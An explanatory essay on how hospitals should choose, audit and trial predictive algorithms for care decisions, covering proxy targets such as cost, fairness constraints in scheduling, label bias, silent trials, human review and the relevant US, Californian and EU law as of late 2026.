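In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) advise organisations to list every algorithm they use, along with its ideal target (what the people making the decision would want to know) and its actual target (what the tool predicts or measures).

| Decision | Ideal target | Actual target |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to enrol for extra care | Health needs, and benefit from the programme | Total cost of care |
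| Whom to see first in an emergency department | A condition that needs immediate attention | The nurse's view of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use |
| Where a patient goes after hospital | Inability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities |
| Whom to offer preventive care | New disease | An insurance record with a code for the disease |
| How to schedule appointments | Voluntary no-shows | Any no-show |

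The third row is easy to overlook. Two patients may move equally well, but the poorer one is less able to pay for help at home.

The last row shows why a clinic has to decide how it will use a prediction before choosing what to predict. A clinic that overbooks wants to predict every no-show, voluntary or not, because the slot is empty either way. One that offers transport wants to find the patients who would come if they could, so a model that suits the first clinic could mislead the second.

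Finding a tool's actual target can take persistence. Staff may say only that it "predicts risk", when the supplier's documents show that it predicts medical spending over the next year. For a scheduler, the hospital should record the whole cost function with its weights, and any throughput target or payment that depends on the result.

The decision also determines which mistakes matter most. Obermeyer and colleagues contrast emergency triage with care management. Quickly assessing someone who turns out to be well uses few resources, so a triage tool should above all avoid missing critical illness. A place in a care programme is expensive, and giving it to the wrong person takes it from someone else.

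The hospital must then choose whether to prioritise patients by need or by benefit. Suppose a care manager could cut one patient's chance of an emergency admission next year from 60% to 54%, and another's from 30% to 15%. The first patient has the greater need, but helping a hundred patients like the second would prevent 15 admissions, compared with 6 for a hundred like the first. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, choosing patients becomes a pure prediction problem only if those with the greatest need also benefit most. Without that assumption, the hospital has to estimate how much the programme helps different patients.

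When places are scarce and treatment helps some people much more than others, ranking patients by benefit seems better than ranking them by need. Need is the better basis for choosing whom to examine, because nobody can judge how much a treatment will help before finding out what is wrong. Ranking by benefit can leave very ill people without care, so a hospital that does this may want to guarantee them some care.

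### A weight and a minimum in a short-staffed week

Developers can include what is missing by changing the label, as the cost score's manufacturer did in the trial that cut the measured bias by 84%. The new label needs the same scrutiny as the old one. In *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022) examined four common models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Like cost, readmission measures the use of care, although it sounds closer to health. The use of care depends on insurance, willingness to seek help and what local hospitals can offer.

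A scheduler minimizes a cost function instead of predicting a label, so its designer can add a weighted term for a quantity the function leaves out or set a limit on that quantity. These two methods can give the same result in an ordinary week but very different results in a bad one.

The example clinic provides new appointments (x) and follow-up care (y), and its resources limit it to x² + y² ≤ 100. A manager can protect follow-up care by setting the program to maximise x + 0.58y, or to maximise x while keeping y at 5 or more. Suppose staff illness then reduces the limit from 100 to 49.

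| Instruction | Normal week | Short-staffed week |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.58 on follow-up care | 8.7 new, 5.0 follow-up | 6.1 new, 3.5 follow-up |
| Minimum of 5 for follow-up care | 8.7 new, 5.0 follow-up | 4.9 new, 5.0 follow-up |

With the weight, both services shrink by 30%. With the minimum, the whole shortage falls on new appointments, which drop by 43%. The weight fixes the rate at which the program trades one service for the other, whereas the minimum fixes the amount of follow-up care and lets that rate vary. In the bad week, the last unit of follow-up care therefore displaces about 1.02 new appointments instead of 0.58. If resources fell below 25, the clinic could not meet the minimum, and the program would need an instruction for that case.

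A minimum suits harms that no gain elsewhere should excuse, such as blindness after a missed eye appointment. A weight suits things people are willing to trade, such as a few minutes in a waiting room, but a manager, a committee or, as in the kidney exchange experiment, the public still has to choose its size. The race-aware schedule used a third method, minimising the waiting of whichever group waited longest.

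Limits have a weakness of their own. Like England's four-hour target, they give no credit for improvements that don't cross the line.

### Can the hospital tell whether it is keeping the limit?

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, studied limits on the difference in waiting between groups of patients. They keep such a limit separate from the weighted objective. The service looks for the policy with the best overall score among those that satisfy

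|ψ(A) − ψ(B)| ≤ κ

where κ is the largest difference allowed, and ψ(A) and ψ(B) summarise the waits of groups A and B. The summary could be the average wait, the wait that 90% of patients do not exceed, or the average of the longest 10% of waits.

A limit of this kind can reduce overall performance, and it takes data to establish which policies meet it. Liu and colleagues show that the choice of summary can affect these two drawbacks very differently. If the two groups' waits have the same distribution apart from a constant shift, limits on all three summaries rule out the same policies and so reduce performance equally. But in a simulation with occasional very long waits, the limit on the longest 10% took more than three times as much data to check as the limit on the average.

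The data requirement also depends on how strict the limit is. Near a critical value κ₀, where the best permitted policy changes,

data needed ∝ 1 / (κ − κ₀)²

so halving the distance from that value quadruples the data needed.

Researchers compared twelve rules for priority and fast-track care in a simulated emergency department. The objective rewarded prompt service and subtracted penalties for patients who gave up waiting and for complicated rules. With a limit on the longest waits and 5,000 simulated days, their best method found the right rule about 80% of the time. With a limit on average waits, it reached 85%. A method that sampled based only on the objective often chose a rule that broke the limit.

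Five thousand days is nearly 14 years. A real department comparing two rules would need far fewer days, but a short pilot may still not show whether the longest waits are equal. The average wait is easier to check, but it can hide the long waits most likely to hurt someone. A hospital should therefore work out how much data it would need to check a promise before making it.

### When fewer predictors work better

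When a developer has only a proxy to train on, more information about each patient makes the model better at predicting the proxy but can make it worse at identifying need.

Suppose a patient's recorded health problems equal need plus access to doctors, and next year's cost equals need plus twice the access, in invented units. Two patients each have 6 recorded problems. One lives far from any clinic and has an access score of 0, so need is 6 and cost will be 6. The other lives next door to a clinic and has an access score of 2, so need is 4 and cost will be 8. A cost model that includes access ranks the healthier patient higher. A model that uses only the recorded problems ranks them equally, which is still imperfect but less harmful.

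Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel proved a general version of this in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. Leaving out a predictor makes predictions of the true outcome more accurate if, among patients who are alike on the other predictors, it rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. The same holds if the predictor has no remaining correlation with the true outcome. The proof uses squared error as the measure of accuracy and assumes that the prediction changes linearly with that predictor. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice that more information helps still holds.

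They tested the idea on the synthetic care-management data that Obermeyer's team released. They used two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and a smaller one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic details. They then counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic conditions the following year. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more of these patients and more Black patients.

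This lends some support to Milliman's explanation of why its cost models, which ignore past costs, showed almost no racial gap. It doesn't show how much a real programme would gain, because the data were synthetic and a count of recorded conditions misses undiagnosed illness. A developer also cannot use ordinary records to check whether the condition holds, because they contain the proxy but not the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people, which may be too small to train a model on but large enough to show which predictors do harm.

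Adding a predictor to make a model fairer can backfire. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained a cost model on synthetic data and found that, at equal scores, White patients cost more than Black patients. Adding race as a predictor closed that gap at the 55th percentile, where doctors start to consider patients for a care programme. But it also widened the racial gap in chronic conditions, because the model had become better at predicting the lower spending on Black patients.

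### Auditing against a different outcome

An audit therefore has to use an outcome that the model was not trained on. The auditor sorts patients into bands by score and compares the health of different patient groups within each band, paying most attention to the bands near the cut-off. Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, written by members of the team behind the 2019 cost study, explains that this comparison needs only the scores and the outcomes. A hospital can do it without seeing inside a supplier's product.

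Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook describes such an audit of emergency triage at a large academic hospital. Emergency doctors and experienced nurses listed the dangerous conditions they would not want to miss. The researchers translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes available in the hospital's records. They found that the existing triage system, the Emergency Severity Index, caught critical conditions much more reliably in White than in Black patients.

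Mhasawade and colleagues' method can expose a biased label only if at least one other outcome is unbiased. No medical record quite meets that standard, since even blood test results exist only for patients who came in and were tested. In practice, evaluators should use several outcomes with different weaknesses, such as diagnoses, test results and deaths, and have clinicians examine a random sample of patients whom the system ranked low. At least one of these checks should play no part in repairing the model. Otherwise the repair will look better than it is, as happened with the relabelled cost score.

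Validation studies compare performance between groups less often than they should. Wang and colleagues' checklist covers whether validation studies report such differences. For the four readmission models, they found no study that compared performance for Black and White patients.

### Measures that would reveal the damage

An audit examines only how a system ranks patients, so a hospital also needs balancing measures. It should choose them by asking how staff could improve the target number without helping anyone. If the target covers new appointments, the balancing measure is the wait for follow-up. If the target is early antibiotics for pneumonia, the hospital should track how many treated patients turn out not to have it. If the target is shorter emergency stays, the hospital could count patients who return within three days or die within thirty.

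An increase in a rare outcome, such as death, takes a long time to detect. Suppose deaths rise from 2.5% to 2.9%, a change as large as the one economists attributed to England's four-hour target. A hospital would need about 26,000 patients before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Return visits are more common, so an increase in them can be detected sooner, although some have nothing to do with a rushed discharge.

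Before launch, the hospital also needs to record the balancing measure and decide what result would make it stop using the system. Otherwise managers can explain away a bad figure after the system has begun to save money.

### Silent trials and randomised rollout

In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients, but staff do not see its output. This is a simple way to check whether a model that worked on old records still works. Jethro Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran one at a children's hospital in Toronto for a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing. The patients' ages and the format of the images had changed, among other things. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91.

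Hospitals that don't check a model before using it can rely on a weak one for years. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a sepsis model that Epic released in 2017 with a claimed AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63.

A silent trial can also show how many patients the software would flag and whether equally ill groups get equal scores. It is the last chance to audit outcomes that the software has not influenced. Once the software is in use, a patient who gets extra care because of a high score may stay well, which makes the score look wrong. But a silent trial cannot show whether staff would act on the output or whether patients would be better off. It also doesn't solve the problem of the patient with a severe allergic reaction, because ordinary care still rescues that patient.

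To find out whether patients benefit, a hospital needs a comparison group, preferably one chosen at random. Randomising individual patients gives a misleading answer when they share a queue. If a trial gave priority to a random half of the scans read by the radiologist who is busy 90% of the time, those scans would wait 16.4 minutes on average and the others 163.6. Comparing the two groups would suggest a saving of 147 minutes, although the overall average wait would still be 90 minutes, the same as without the software. Randomising by day, as in the English lung cancer trial, only partly solves this, because queues carry over from one day to the next.

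A safer design randomises whole clinics or hospitals, each with its own queue. A hospital group can introduce the software at its sites one after another in random order, then compare the sites that have it with those still waiting. This comparison captures the effect on every patient, including those the software moved back in the queue. The trial requires several sites, and it may end before managers learn how to manipulate the measure. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends audits by group before launch and monitoring afterwards.

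### What a reviewer can catch

Human review, which suppliers often name as the final safeguard, had little effect on the Black share of enrolled patients in the cost-score study. The doctors' choices raised it by less than one percentage point compared with random selection.

Experiments suggest that people are poor at noticing when a model is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians judged the causes correctly 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by about 3 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11. Showing the clinicians how the biased model reached its answers did not significantly help. Wang and colleagues' checklist cites a similar result from pathologists distinguishing types of liver cancer.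 A model improved their accuracy when it was right and reduced it when it was wrong.

People can also respond to the same score differently depending on whom it describes. In another experiment the checklist cites, judges read descriptions of invented defendants, with or without a risk estimate. The estimate lowered the chance of prison for better-off defendants from 59.5% to 44.4% and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8% to 61.2%. The experiment tested judges rather than nurses, but hospital staff who phoned patients about appointments also seemed to skip some names on their list.

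An override rate alone doesn't show how carefully staff review a tool's recommendations. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which were irrelevant. A low rate could mean that the tool is good or that reviewers approve everything. A hospital learns more by tracking what happens to patients when staff accept a recommendation and when they override it, or by giving staff practice cases in which the recommendation is wrong.

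The time spent on each decision also matters. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that these reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care, but no doctor can consider a patient's circumstances in about a second.

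Review works best when reviewers have information the model doesn't have, have time to use it and lose nothing by disagreeing. Even then, they can correct only the cases that reach them, and a patient whom a cost score ranks at the 40th percentile never appears on a doctor's list.

### Should some decisions avoid prediction altogether?

Wang and colleagues argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that better checks are not enough. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. This includes care-management scores and no-show models, but not handwritten triage rules or software that looks for a clot already visible on a scan. They examined eight such systems, including one from Optum, and found at least partial evidence that each of seven objections applied to every system. They conclude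 that these systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them.

Several of the objections concern familiar faults, such as poor proxies and people gaming the measure. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a student may be likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city, and extra teaching won't change that. Focusing on prediction can also narrow the choice of remedies. A court that concentrates on predicting who will miss a hearing may neglect ways to help people attend, and a clinic may overbook when it could arrange transport. Giving people a proper chance to challenge a decision also takes staff time, which the system was often meant to save.

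Unaided judgment has objectives too, but nobody has written them down. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human decisions are noisy, costly and often biased, and that people can make them without stating a goal. A doctor who favours patients who keep asking, for example, follows a rule that no auditor can inspect. The Brookings article argues that a biased algorithm may be easier to fix than a biased person, and the relabelled cost score is some evidence for that.

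A hospital could instead use a simple scoring formula that staff can work out by hand. Wang and colleagues point out that such formulas are often about as accurate as machine learning. Patients and staff can read the formula and argue about it, and the hospital can test it the same way it would test a model.

It seems right to put the burden of proof on developers, provided that their models are judged against current practice and not perfection. The burden should be heavier when the decision is avoidable, as when a clinic double-books the people it expects to miss their appointments. An emergency department has to put patients in some order, so a model that does it better than nurses alone is worth using even if it makes mistakes. If a hospital can neither find nor collect an outcome close to its ideal target, it should stop using the model, which is also the last resort in Obermeyer and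 colleagues' playbook.

### Legal duties in late 2026

Three laws bear directly on these systems, and none of them requires anyone to show that the objective is the right one.

The American rule is section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). It forbids hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". These organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the rule covers software, paper triage flowcharts and tools for judging medical necessity, but only where they support clinical decisions that affect care, so overbooking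 software probably falls outside it.

These duties took effect in May 2025 and appear to remain in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Tennessee v. Kennedy struck down other parts of the 2024 regulation that contains them. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government will not enforce those parts. HHS (2026), the US health department, describes them as provisions on gender identity and says that core protections remain. Enforcement of the duties is less certain. The American College of Radiology has pointed to changed priorities, a reorganised department and the removal of online guidance. An executive order of April 2025 also told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent.

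The duty to look for risky tools depends on a tool's inputs, but the cost score's bias came from its label. A hospital would have had to examine that score because it used age and sex. A model without any of the listed inputs could have the same bias and not be covered by the duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. Courts can consider whether a proxy is justified, but usually only after it has harmed someone. Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook cites Dothard v. Rawlinson, a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that had used height and weight as proxies for strength.

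California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs state-regulated health plans and insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. The software must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician may refuse care as unnecessary. An insurer that turned a 17-day average into a limit for everyone would break this law. The law also requires insurers to review their tools periodically for accuracy, but it doesn't specify what the tools should be accurate about or regulate what reviewers earn for refusing care.

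The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk, along with software that prioritizes ambulance dispatch. It does not name ordinary appointment scheduling. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its requirements on high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as triage.

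Whichever date applies, the Act comes closest to regulating the objective. A supplier must state in its technical documents what the system is designed to optimise for and why it made the main design choices. It must also state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, so the supplier of a cost score would have to write down that it uses spending to stand for illness. Regulators can ask to see these documents, but patients have no general right to them. Unless the software is also a medical device that needs outside assessment, the supplier checks its own compliance. It could meet the documentation duty by stating that its triage system predicts hospital admission, without showing that admission is a good guide to who should be seen first.
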